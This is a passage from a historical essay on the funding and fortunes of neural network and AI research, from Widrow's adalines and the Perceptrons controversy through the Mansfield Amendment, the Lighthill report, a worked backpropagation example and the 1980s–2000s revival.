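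Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University came fairly close. In 1960 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised their own learning rule for a single unit, which they called an adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron". The rule used the weighted sum before the threshold was applied, so it could measure the size of an error as well as detect it. They then built the madaline, a machine made of many adalines that decided its output by majority vote. When the majority was wrong, the machine adjusted whichever of the wrong adalines was closest to changing its vote. This worked because the second layer was a fixed majority vote, so the group knew how much each adaline contributed to the output.

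They also tried making the second layer adjustable, and in 1962 Widrow reported successful experiments with a network of three units in the first layer and one in the second. But the group never found a general rule as reliable as the one for a single layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they had tried repeatedly, and that this failure, more than anything else, was why he stopped.

Widrow gave that interview after backpropagation had made the missing method famous, so hindsight may have influenced his memory. But documents from the time support his account. Hawkins identified the problem in 1961, Rosenblatt listed it among fifteen open problems in 1962, and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote in 1965 that no efficient training procedure was known.

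### Three groups, three exits

Around 1965, Widrow's group found that the same learning rule could tune an antenna to ignore a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to send more data down a telephone line and to cancel echoes on long-distance calls. Widrow compared this success with the frustrations of neural networks and, in his words, "basically stopped on neural nets". His group changed what "adaline" stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element". The method became part of telecommunications, but its use there did not address the problem of building a machine that could learn to see.

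SRI, a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park, had joined the field after Rosenblatt visited uninvited around 1959, looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights. Charles Rosen and his colleagues built them using magnetic cores. Their machine, Minos, had 6,600 weights, compared with 512 in the Mark 1 and about 1,000 in the largest madaline.

The results were discouraging. In one early test, Minos had to learn 75 slides of military map symbols. After 75 passes through the set, it was still making about five mistakes per pass on these training slides when a projector fault ended the experiment. The Army contract ran out in January 1966.

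By then the group was hiring Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Its next project was Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions using an explicit model of the room. Rosen recalled that it took one and a half to two years to persuade the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. SRI became a leading centre of symbolic AI, so the neural network field lost its largest hardware group.

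Rosenblatt, who had moved to Cornell University's main campus in Ithaca, kept working on perceptrons. There he also studied whether brain extracts could transfer learned behaviour between rats, and looked for a way to detect planets around other stars. His last perceptron, Tobermory, filled a large room. He wanted it to recognise a passing mouse by sight and sound and name it aloud.

### Money and computers

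The Office of Naval Research (ONR), Rosenblatt's main sponsor, offered much smaller sums than ARPA. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that ONR had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer where ARPA had hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. For ten years from 1964, ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding, and it concentrated the money on a few centres of symbolic AI, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

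Accounts of Rosenblatt's funding don't quite agree. Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell, said after Rosenblatt's death that Rosenblatt had recently had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. That total may include grants for his work on rats and astronomy. O'Brien blamed the later collapse of this funding on the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 rule that tied military research money to military needs. But Denicoff was certain that well before Minsky and Papert's book appeared, Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums.

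More money might not have rescued the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Denicoff also warned against assuming that more money would have brought more progress. Both men had a reason to defend their agency's decisions, but without a way to train a second layer, a bigger Mark 1 would mostly have been a bigger single-layer perceptron.

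ARPA's money also bought computers, which let a student at MIT test an idea by writing a program. The SRI group didn't get a computer for simulations until June 1964, so for four years it had to build hardware to test its ideas.

Even so, scarce computing can't explain why nobody found a training method. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, describes a small network from the 1980s that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 repetitions. At a generous 200 arithmetic steps per repetition, the whole run takes fewer than 450,000 steps. The IBM 704 used in the 1958 demonstration could perform several thousand steps a second, so it would have finished within minutes. It could not have run a network large enough to be useful, but a convincing small example might have kept people in the field while they waited for better machines.

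### Did the book kill the field?

The popular story still circulates. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, lists the theorems in *Perceptrons* beside the false conclusions that people drew from them, and holds that the gap between the two set the field back by more than a decade. Minsky had earlier claimed a similar effect with some pride, saying in a 1981 *New Yorker* profile that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book had stopped them. He thought the book had been too good, because it proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do.

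Perceptron research was declining before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, excluded neural networks in 1963 on the grounds that their progress was "barely discernible". Minsky told Olazaran that people were getting worried by 1965, and that SRI had given up perceptrons by the time it hired Raphael. Widrow's group and SRI had both left the field by about 1966.

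The arguments in *Perceptrons*, however, were older than the book. Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, argued about perceptrons at conferences from the late 1950s, and Minsky published some of his main objections in 1961. Researchers of the period confirmed that this criticism had hurt them long before 1969. The book therefore can't be blamed for researchers leaving the field before it appeared, but Minsky and Papert may still share some responsibility for those departures.

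In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that symbolic AI shaped how people interpreted *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's side and Minsky's side could both interpret the book's theorems in their own favour, and the theorems didn't show that neural networks as a whole were a dead end. People drew that conclusion because symbolic AI had ARPA's support, the computers and a growing list of working programs, while Rosenblatt's side had almost nobody left to argue its case. Olazaran calls this the "official" interpretation and notes that people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

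Olazaran's account is convincing on the conjecture about extra layers, where researchers came to treat a guess by two eminent critics as an established result. It is weaker on the machines. Olazaran assumes that technical superiority is the outcome of a scientific controversy and so can't be its cause. But Widrow, who had no stake in symbolic AI, badly wanted to train a second layer and failed, and rhetoric from MIT didn't cause that failure.

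Papert responded in 1988 by retelling the story as Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen whom a jealous sister science had sent to kill Snow White. He admitted to "some hostility" and said they had been driven partly by seeing money and effort go into misleading practical applications. But he denied that they had meant to kill neural networks. He wrote that more than half the book was findings in the perceptron's favour, and that its real question was which tasks such machines are good for. He blamed AI's habit of looking for one universal mechanism, which made it "almost inevitable" that the field would treat a study of particular limits as a judgement on neural networks in general.

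The reply is partly persuasive. The book does say that its judgement on extra layers needs testing. But Papert was writing after the revival of neural networks, when it suited him to play down the old verdict, while Minsky made his boast in 1981, before the revival. Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered both men as indifferent to his results and politically hostile.

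The lack of a training method probably did the most damage, since it stopped all three groups and two of them left the field soon afterwards. Symbolic AI's money and computers were the next most important factor, because they gave the SRI group a better-funded field to move to and gave students little reason to take its place. The proofs mattered mainly to outsiders, who after 1969 had a respectable reason not to reconsider perceptrons. A field with dozens of independent groups might have survived all this, but Olazaran found only three main projects, and the departure of two left Rosenblatt isolated. Minsky and Papert, by contrast, thought there had been as many as a hundred projects, large and small.

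Frank Rosenblatt drowned in a sailing accident in Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. Perceptron research had halted at least five years earlier, so his death didn't cause the halt. But he had been the field's recruiter, travelling between laboratories to persuade strangers to build perceptrons, and nobody took over that job.

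## The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report, 1969 to 1975

The head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of a research programme, and others have held it responsible for closing von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill has a similar reputation for ending the country's research on artificial intelligence. Both stories describe a funding cliff, a sudden large fall in the money available to a field. The American cut was much smaller than its reputation suggests. The British cut did real damage, though probably to fewer groups than popular accounts imply.

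### What the Mansfield Amendment cut

The amendment was section 203 of the defence procurement act for 1970, which became law in November 1969. It allowed the Pentagon to spend that year's money on a research project only if the project had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". In April 1970 Senator Mike Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, to check how the Pentagon had applied the rule.

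GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) provides the best evidence of the Mansfield Amendment's direct effect. The Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of those, 220 had funding for fiscal year 1970, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the $379 million available. GAO warned that this figure understated the loss because projects usually received their money in instalments over several years. The Air Force, for example, dropped 72 projects that cost $3.9 million in 1970 but had received nearly $19 million before that, and many of them would probably have received more.

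The 220 projects averaged $40,000 each in 1970 dollars. That was trivial to the Pentagon but about what the Office of Naval Research could offer a perceptron group, so a single decision could close a small laboratory. Many of the dropped projects that GAO described were in physics, pure mathematics or medicine. The Navy had funded research on preventing tooth decay for 14 years, and stopped because most sailors didn't serve long enough.

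ARPA interpreted the Mansfield Amendment broadly and disqualified no projects. GAO thought some of ARPA's choices were questionable, including a nearly $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural science. But the amendment did not directly take any money from ARPA, AI's main funder.

The strict wording also applied only to funds for fiscal year 1970, which ended in June 1970. For the following year, Congress required only that research have a potential relationship to a military function. GAO later examined this test as it applied to defence contractors' own research.

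Some of the dropped work could move to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research. The government raised the foundation's budget request for 1971, partly to support projects of high scientific merit that the Pentagon no longer funded. Researchers who had lost a military contract still had to persuade new officials, and the amount of work the foundation took over is far less certain than the amount the Pentagon dropped.

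The law may have done more harm by making officials cautious. Nobody told the reviewers what "direct and apparent" meant, and a Pentagon official told GAO that there should be no specific criteria, so decisions varied widely. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of the 28 projects with 1970 funding that its field offices had disqualified. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 general physics projects, and its final reviewers rejected 47. From December 1969, the manager of any new or continuing project also had to justify it in writing on military grounds. The safest course for officials was not to propose doubtful work, and the 434 don't include work that was never proposed.

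This pressure predated the amendment. Before the Air Force began its review under the new law, the GAO had criticised it for supporting basic research not closely related to its mission. A programme manager who favoured unusual research would have had reason to worry in 1969 even without the amendment.

### The closing of the Biological Computer Laboratory

The Biological Computer Laboratory depended on managers with unusual tastes. Von Foerster set it up with Air Force money, according to the University of Illinois' *Heinz von Foerster*. The university paid only a fraction of the costs, and research grants covered even the secretary's salary.

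Umpleby cited the Mansfield Amendment as a cause of the laboratory's end. The historian Albert Müller compared that explanation with von Foerster's letters from the time. In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, he accepts that the political climate mattered but traces the crisis to a single office, the Directorate of Information Sciences in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Two of its officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, had supported adventurous work at several universities. They lost their positions, and the Air Force dissolved the directorate.

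The change came with almost no warning. Ernst von Glasersfeld, whose group at the University of Georgia depended on the same office, recalled that Wooster and Swanson had promised him a larger contract and at least one more staff member. On 6 January 1970, when he had three other people on the payroll, he learned by telegram that there was no money and had been none since December.

The timing makes the amendment a plausible cause. It became law in November 1969, and the Pentagon ordered its review of research on 2 December. But von Glasersfeld said the officials were removed mainly because they were civilians in a military office. The Air Force also turned down a proposal by the logician Gotthard Günther, one of the laboratory's senior members, in August 1970, after the fiscal year covered by the strict wording had ended. The Air Force may have used the new law as a reason to close the directorate,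 but the letters are more direct evidence that the loss of two patrons was the cause.

Von Foerster then spent three years looking for replacements. In July 1970 he was travelling to Washington almost every second week, and described it as a madhouse where everyone feared dismissal or transfer. By August 1972 he was paying the laboratory's expenses himself. In May 1973 the last government office that hadn't yet refused him made clear that it did not intend to support his work. A rule that applied to one year's money can't easily explain so many refusals over three years.

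Support for the laboratory's work had also become harder to find. The laboratory belonged to the electrical engineering department, where Müller thinks it had never fitted in, and its members' interests had grown more radical. In 1973 von Foerster tried to find an American post for his collaborator Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist. According to von Foerster's wife, Mai, the people he approached replied that Maturana had done nothing but philosophise for years and that they had no use for philosophers. Funders may well have felt the same about von Foerster. He did not want to spend his last working years teaching introductory electrical engineering, so he retired at 65, and the laboratory closed because there was no successor to run it.

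In *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, Hutchinson counts 25 grants over the laboratory's life. Even with that many grants, a laboratory can depend on a few officials for its funding.

### Why the Science Research Council asked an outsider

British AI was concentrated at Edinburgh and Sussex. Donald Michie, who had worked with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park, started the Edinburgh group in a flat in 1963. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, helped it grow into a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. The department's leaders then quarrelled so seriously that the university considered giving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's research group its own department, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). *Brain boxes* also reports that the council was worried about AI's failure to deliver promised results.

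Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* recounts that Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council's computing budget had to cover AI along with the rest of computer science.

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a blander explanation, writing that he was asked because the council was receiving more and more applications from several disciplines and its chairman wanted an independent view from outside the field. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and presented the result as a "highly personal view".

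Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, disputed that the council had commissioned the report. The council's own Computing Science Committee had just reviewed the subject and marked machine intelligence for increased support. The chairman, Brian Flowers, read that review in draft and then asked Lighthill for a report on his own initiative. Michie was hardly neutral, since he led the group with the most to lose, but Lighthill also named the chairman as the person who commissioned him. The committee's review shows that the council's computing specialists still had confidence in AI in 1972.

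### Three categories and an explosion

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs to recognise printed characters or work out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between the two and consisted mainly of building robots. He used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

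Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped. Automation fitted naturally into control engineering and computer science, and brain modelling into psychology and neurobiology. The case for AI as a single field therefore rested on the work meant to bridge the two, and he concluded that this work was failing. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with neighbouring fields absorbing the useful parts, much as they had absorbed cybernetics.

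His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program has to consider. If a program searching for a sequence of moves to solve a puzzle has 10 options at each step, there are 100 possible sequences of two steps and 1,000 of three. Each further step multiplies the total by the number of options. The table compares this program with one that can rule out all but 3 options at each step.

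| Steps | Sequences with 10 options per step | Sequences with 3 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 8 | 100 million | 6,561 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 531,441 |

If each step has 10 options, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Reducing the number of options helps much more, and AI researchers did this with heuristics, or rules of thumb about which options are worth trying.

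Lighthill objected that the heuristics came from people. Chess programs had reached the level of a good county club player in England, but he credited that to the human knowledge in their formulas for scoring positions, with the computer contributing speed and reliability. He considered Dendral, a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory data, excellent work, and also attributed its success to the detailed chemistry its designers had put in. If every new subject needed that much human knowledge, a general-purpose intelligence was a long way off.

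The best counterexample was a program by Terry Winograd at MIT, which could hold a conversation about a few blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it greatly, but it was slow even on a large computer, and he expected combinatorial explosion to prevent it from being extended to a much wider subject.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, thought Lighthill had left AI's main purpose out of his classification. *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* describes that purpose as the study of information and problem solving in their own right, whether or not the results have an application or resemble a brain. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Someone who studies look-ahead is therefore doing neither automation nor brain science, and has no reason to justify the work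 as a bridge between them.

McCarthy also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. He disagreed with Lighthill about chess too, because experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered more than scoring the final positions. He saw the need to put in detailed knowledge as a research problem, since nobody yet knew how to represent what people know about the world in a form that a program could use.

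Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, had made a similar case in a reply printed with the report, which Chilton Computing reproduces. He wanted the letter B to stand for basic research. The programming languages that all of AI relied on had come mostly from that work, and he thought supporting automation without basic research would be a disaster.

As these replies show, Lighthill's evidence that general methods had disappointed people didn't prove that basic research was pointless. But McCarthy conceded that AI had so far had only moderate success. He complained that many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, meaning they got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He also wished that inventors of general schemes would express their hopes more cautiously.

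Lighthill's forecast for the years up to 2000 was more accurate than his critics allowed. He reported a general view that systems able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they didn't. He thought anything after 2000 was too uncertain to influence a research decision in 1972, so he gave no weight to the possibility that such systems would arrive soon afterwards.

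### Agar's reinterpretation

In *What is science for?*, the historian Agar (2020) argues that Lighthill, a mathematician, saw no place for basic research on intelligence because he had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar drew on Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library. Agar also finds that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill an initial steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared.

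Lighthill expected automation research to do best when researchers immersed themselves in a particular industry's problems, and brain modelling when it stayed close to experimental data. He cited computer map-making, which he had helped to oversee, to show how much depended on the details of a subject. A researcher who wanted to study intelligence in general was bound to do badly by this standard, however good the programs were.

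On this interpretation, McCarthy and Lighthill disagreed less about what AI had achieved than about what would count as an achievement. The council already had doubts about AI and chose a reviewer who was likely to share them. This weakens the idea that Lighthill judged AI as a neutral outsider, though it doesn't make his technical criticisms wrong.

### What British AI lost

Popular accounts disagree about whether the report shut down AI research in Britain or left only a few universities doing it. The published text can't settle this, because Lighthill removed all his comments on specific British work before publication and made no costed recommendations.

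The clearest loss was Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to assemble objects. Michie says its funding ended in February 1973, two months before he says the report was published, but officials had been able to read it privately since the previous year. He describes a "wholesale shut-down" in which people lost their jobs and equipment, and recalls that most of the trained researchers affected found places abroad.

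"Wholesale" is probably too strong for British AI as a whole, though it may be fair for Michie's own group. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* divides the field's history there into four periods of about ten years, and only the first ends with the Lighthill report. Longuet-Higgins's unit laid the foundations for a later department of cognitive science. Logic programming, a way of writing programs as logical statements, had roots in another Edinburgh department and was still active in the 1980s. Chilton Computing's account also says that AI research continued, but it describes a massive loss of confidence in the field among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

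Work that researchers could present as computer science or psychology, as Lighthill had recommended, fared best. Robotics and machine learning had more trouble. British AI had stalled for about nine years when a research council meeting on "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" in September 1982 led to new money through the Alvey Programme, a government effort to strengthen British computing. Part of the field revived under this cumbersome name, which Michie believed officials had invented to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He also believed that machine learning still didn't fit the programme easily.

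### Doubts before the cuts

Both fields had already lost some supporters when their funding was cut. Von Foerster's later proposals failed one after another, even at offices unconnected to the Air Force directorate. In Britain, the council's chairman had doubts before Lighthill wrote his report, though the council's specialists were recommending more support at the time. The report then spread those doubts to people who had no strong opinion of AI. The cuts therefore worsened an existing decline, especially at Edinburgh, where researchers with a working robot lost the means to continue.

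A few people's doubts did so much damage because researchers depended on a single funder. Lighthill observed that American AI could get money from the military, and that several British researchers had told him they wanted to keep their work civilian. That was an honourable preference, but it left them with few other sources of money when the Science Research Council changed its mind. American AI was just as dependent on ARPA. It came through 1970 unharmed because ARPA chose to interpret the amendment generously, and other officials could have interpreted it differently.

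Extra funders protect a research group only if they decide independently. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of abandoning a subject in a given year. A group with one funder then has a 10 percent chance of losing all its money that year, while a group with three independent funders has a 0.1 percent chance. If all three follow the same report or fear the same senator, though, the risk could be close to 10 percent again. The Norwegian cybernetics department was safer because some of its support came from companies that wanted to hire its graduates.

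## The return of neural networks, 1980 to 2012

Lighthill thought brain modelling belonged with psychology and neurobiology, and neural network research continued in those disciplines during the 1970s. Olazaran names a dozen people who continued it, few of them near the main AI laboratories. Most described their work in other terms. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw studied topographic maps, the orderly wiring between two sheets of nerve cells. Willshaw, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen studied associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole stored pattern from part of it. Psychologists could be interested in a theory of memory regardless of their opinion of perceptrons.

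Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972 under Longuet-Higgins. Hinton later told Communications of the ACM that people had thought he was "completely crazy" to work on neural networks. The researchers who remained hardly made up a field, since many didn't know one another's work. In June 1979 Hinton and Anderson held a small meeting in La Jolla, California, to bring some of them together.

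### A training method without an audience

In the early 1970s, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out the method the field lacked for training a network's middle layer. He recalled showing it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. Minsky remembered the idea, but told Olazaran that he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and such procedures usually got stuck. According to Werbos, his examiners didn't consider the neural network version enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead applied the method to political forecasting, and neural network researchers didn't take it up.

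A reader of *Perceptrons* in 1975 could have learned that its theorems didn't cover networks with more adjustable layers, and that training such networks was an open problem. An exceptionally well-informed reader could also have read Werbos's thesis. Neither document showed that large networks could do anything useful. Most AI researchers had reached a different verdict, but the fair one in 1975 was that the question was open and almost nobody was working on it.

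### How backpropagation learns exclusive-or

David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986 as backpropagation. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France developed similar techniques at about the same time.

Their units replace the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve. If *s* is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs minus its threshold, the unit's output is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). This is 0.5 when *s* is zero, close to 1 when *s* is large, and close to 0 when *s* is far below zero. Every small change to a weight now has some effect on the output, which isn't true of an all-or-nothing unit, and the slope of the curve gives the direction and size of that effect. For an output *y*, the slope is *y*(1 − *y*).

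For example, a network might have two inputs, two middle units called A and B, and one output unit. All four connections from the inputs start with a weight of 1. A's threshold is 0 and B's is 2. The output unit has a threshold of 1 and weights of 1 from A and −1 from B. The trainer turns on only the first input, and the correct output is 1.

1. Signals run forward. For A, *s* is 1 and the output is 0.731. For B, *s* is −1 and the output is 0.269. For the output unit, *s* is 0.731 − 0.269 − 1 = −0.538, which gives 0.369.
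2. The output is 0.631 too low. Multiplying this by the output unit's slope, 0.233, gives an error signal of 0.147.
3. The error signal runs backward. Each middle unit receives 0.147 times its weight to the output unit, times its own slope of 0.197. That makes 0.029 for A and −0.029 for B, so A should have been more active and B less.
4. Each weight changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the signal it carried. (Researchers also multiply by a learning rate, which is 1 here.) Each threshold moves by its unit's error signal in the opposite direction.

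| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from first input to A | 1 | 1.029 |
| Weight from first input to B | 1 | 0.971 |
| Weight from A to output unit | 1 | 1.107 |
| Weight from B to output unit | −1 | −0.960 |
| Threshold of A | 0 | −0.029 |
| Threshold of B | 2 | 2.029 |
| Threshold of output unit | 1 | 0.853 |

The same inputs now produce 0.431, up from 0.369. The trainer goes through all four patterns repeatedly, often thousands of times, and the useful changes accumulate. One solution has weights of 6 on every input connection, thresholds of 3 for A and 9 for B, weights of 8 and −8 to the output unit, and an output threshold of 4.

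| Inputs | Right answer | Output with starting weights | Output with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

In the solution, unit A responds when either input is on, and unit B responds only when both are. The network learns these roles without the trainer specifying them. This was the advance over Rosenblatt's machine, whose middle units had fixed connections.

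Backpropagation always moves towards a smaller error, so it can get stuck where every small step increases the error even though a better solution exists further away. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice. One of their networks learned parity for four inputs after 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that they couldn't tell whether this was a good result without a theory of why it took so many passes. Papert added that the published examples were toy problems and, correctly, that nobody had shown the method would work on larger ones. That remained the best objection for more than twenty years.

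### A movement forms

Two groups of newcomers joined the survivors in the early 1980s. The physicists mostly came through John Hopfield of the California Institute of Technology, who in 1982 described an associative memory using the mathematics of magnets. Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. Hopfield defined an "energy" for the network that falls whenever a unit changes state, so the network must eventually settle. The states where it settles are its memories, and a damaged pattern tends to settle into the nearest one. Two other researchers had circulated a similar result in 1981 and attracted much less attention, so Hopfield's standing as a physicist probably helped. Olazaran quotes one estimate that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people in the field by the start of 1986. Physics Today's *Nobel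 Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* covers the 2024 prize that Hopfield and Hinton shared.

The other newcomers were psychologists. Rumelhart, James McClelland and Donald Norman had worked within symbolic AI and grown dissatisfied with how it handled memory, perception and common sense. In 1981 some of them formed a group with Hinton at the University of California, San Diego, called Parallel Distributed Processing, or PDP. Some of their allies argued that the brain must do a great deal at once, as a neural network does, because nerve cells are slow. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can perform complex recognition tasks in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for fewer than a hundred steps in sequence, whereas AI programs of the day needed millions.

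The PDP group's two volumes came out in 1986, and Minsky and Papert called them the "connectionist manifesto". Connectionism is the approach to AI in which networks of simple units learn by adjusting the connections between them. NETtalk attracted even more attention. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained this network over a summer to turn English text into speech. It reached 95 percent accuracy on the text it was trained on and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. A commercial program built from hand-written rules did better, but it had taken years to develop.

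A 1985 meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara had 60 participants. A 1987 conference in San Diego had 1,500, and the next year's had 2,200. Widrow, who had left the field two decades earlier, went to a 1986 meeting in Utah where nobody recognised him. When a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from 1963, Widrow raised his hand and introduced himself.

### Who paid for the 1980s revival

Hinton's most important early patron was the System Development Foundation. It was created in 1969, when the System Development Corporation, a non-profit that had written software for the US Air Force, became a commercial company. The foundation took most of the company's shares but could not sell them until December 1980. Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* recounts that the trustees wanted to support important projects that other funders were unlikely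 to take on. They also chose to spend everything within a few years, and closed the foundation in 1988. Hinton has described a call from a stranger at the foundation who, as retold in Slashdot's *The Believers*, wanted to fund research that "either won't work" or would take a long time to work.

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists three grants from the foundation between 1982 and 1985, totalling $571,223. They supported the work that led to the Boltzmann machine, a network he designed with Sejnowski and David Ackley. It could train its middle units, though slowly, before backpropagation was widely known. The foundation was close to indispensable for Hinton himself, since the only other grant he lists for those years is $62,000 from the Sloan Foundation for workshops, which he shared with Sejnowski.

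It mattered less to the PDP group as a whole. The National Science Foundation supported research by Rumelhart and McClelland, and Norman had money from the Sloan Foundation to bring young scientists together, according to the Golden Goose Award's *AWARDEES*. The US Office of Naval Research, which had once sponsored Rosenblatt, gave Hinton and McClelland $394,843 for 1986 and 1987.

Charles Smith, the foundation's director of programmes, may also have missed a chance. Werbos told Olazaran that in 1981, when Smith was still at MIT, he asked Smith to support a project applying his own training method to neural networks. Smith agreed that the idea was workable but turned Werbos down as the wrong person for it. This is only Werbos's account, and he had reason to feel overlooked. If it is accurate, even a patron who liked risky projects judged the idea partly by who proposed it.

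DARPA, the US defence research agency formerly called ARPA, began a study of neural networks in October 1987, with Widrow as director. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, less than a third of the proposed yearly rate. The programme's manager, Jasper Lupo, thought the technology "more important than the atom bomb". Fields, a more senior official, called the programme a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems, and admitted that the theory couldn't yet support that belief.

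By one count, the field had already grown from 200 researchers in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, so DARPA's money came after the take-off. Earlier funders have a stronger, though still limited, claim to have caused it. At least four people or groups discovered backpropagation independently, so someone would probably have introduced it without the System Development Foundation. The foundation's money mattered because it helped build a community that noticed the method. Werbos had no such community when he developed the method in 1974, and nothing came of it then.

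### The second slump

The excitement faded in the mid-1990s. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton describes the 1980s as "Lots of hype plus a few real applications" and says that in the 1990s other machine learning methods were strong competitors on modest-sized datasets. One of these was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. Its training can't get stuck in a poor solution, whereas someone using backpropagation had to choose the number of units, the learning rate and the starting weights, and could still end up with a poor one. Most researchers had small datasets, so it made sense for them to switch.

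Adding layers didn't help much either, because the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through each one. In the exclusive-or example, it fell from 0.147 to 0.029 in one layer. A smooth unit's slope is never more than 0.25, so each further layer cuts the signal to a quarter or less unless large weights make up for it. After five such layers, less than a thousandth remains, and the earliest layers barely learn.

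This slump was milder than the one around 1970. The field had journals, a society with 3,500 members in 1989, and a training method that everyone could use. Hinton also had funding. In 1998 he founded a computational neuroscience unit at University College London with £10 million over ten years from the Gatsby Foundation, a British charity. He left for Toronto in 2001, and from 2002 a Canadian research chair provided $200,000 a year. But by then neural networks lacked standing among other machine learning researchers.

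An observer in 2003 could have known that networks trained with backpropagation had been reading handwritten postcodes since 1989, and that computing had been getting cheaper for half a century. In 1987 Sejnowski had estimated that if the cost of computing kept falling tenfold every five years, by about 2015 $3 million would buy as much processing power as the brain has. He doubted that existing technology could keep up that pace, and estimates of the brain's power are very rough, but anyone could have extended the trend. The observer couldn't have known whether larger networks would outperform competing methods, since more data might have helped those methods just as much. It was therefore reasonable to spend a small part of a research budget on neural networks, but not most of it.

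### The Canadian programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now CIFAR, supported Hinton as a fellow from 1987 to 1998, and in 2003 it gave him $10,000 to develop a proposal for a research programme. The programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, started in 2004 under his leadership. CIFAR (2024) names Yoshua Bengio and the vision researcher David Fleet among those who proposed it, and LeCun as another early member. The programme's aim was to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways. At the 2007 summer school, researchers on biological vision taught alongside Hinton and Bengio.

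Accounts of the budget differ. *How artificial intelligence revolution* (2016) puts it at about $10 million over ten years and describes CIFAR as almost the only organisation then backing neural networks. Hinton lists $2.5 million for the first five years and another $2.5 million for a renewal in 2009. His figures are probably more reliable for the money he directed, though the larger total may include other costs. His other grants cast doubt on the claim that CIFAR was almost alone.

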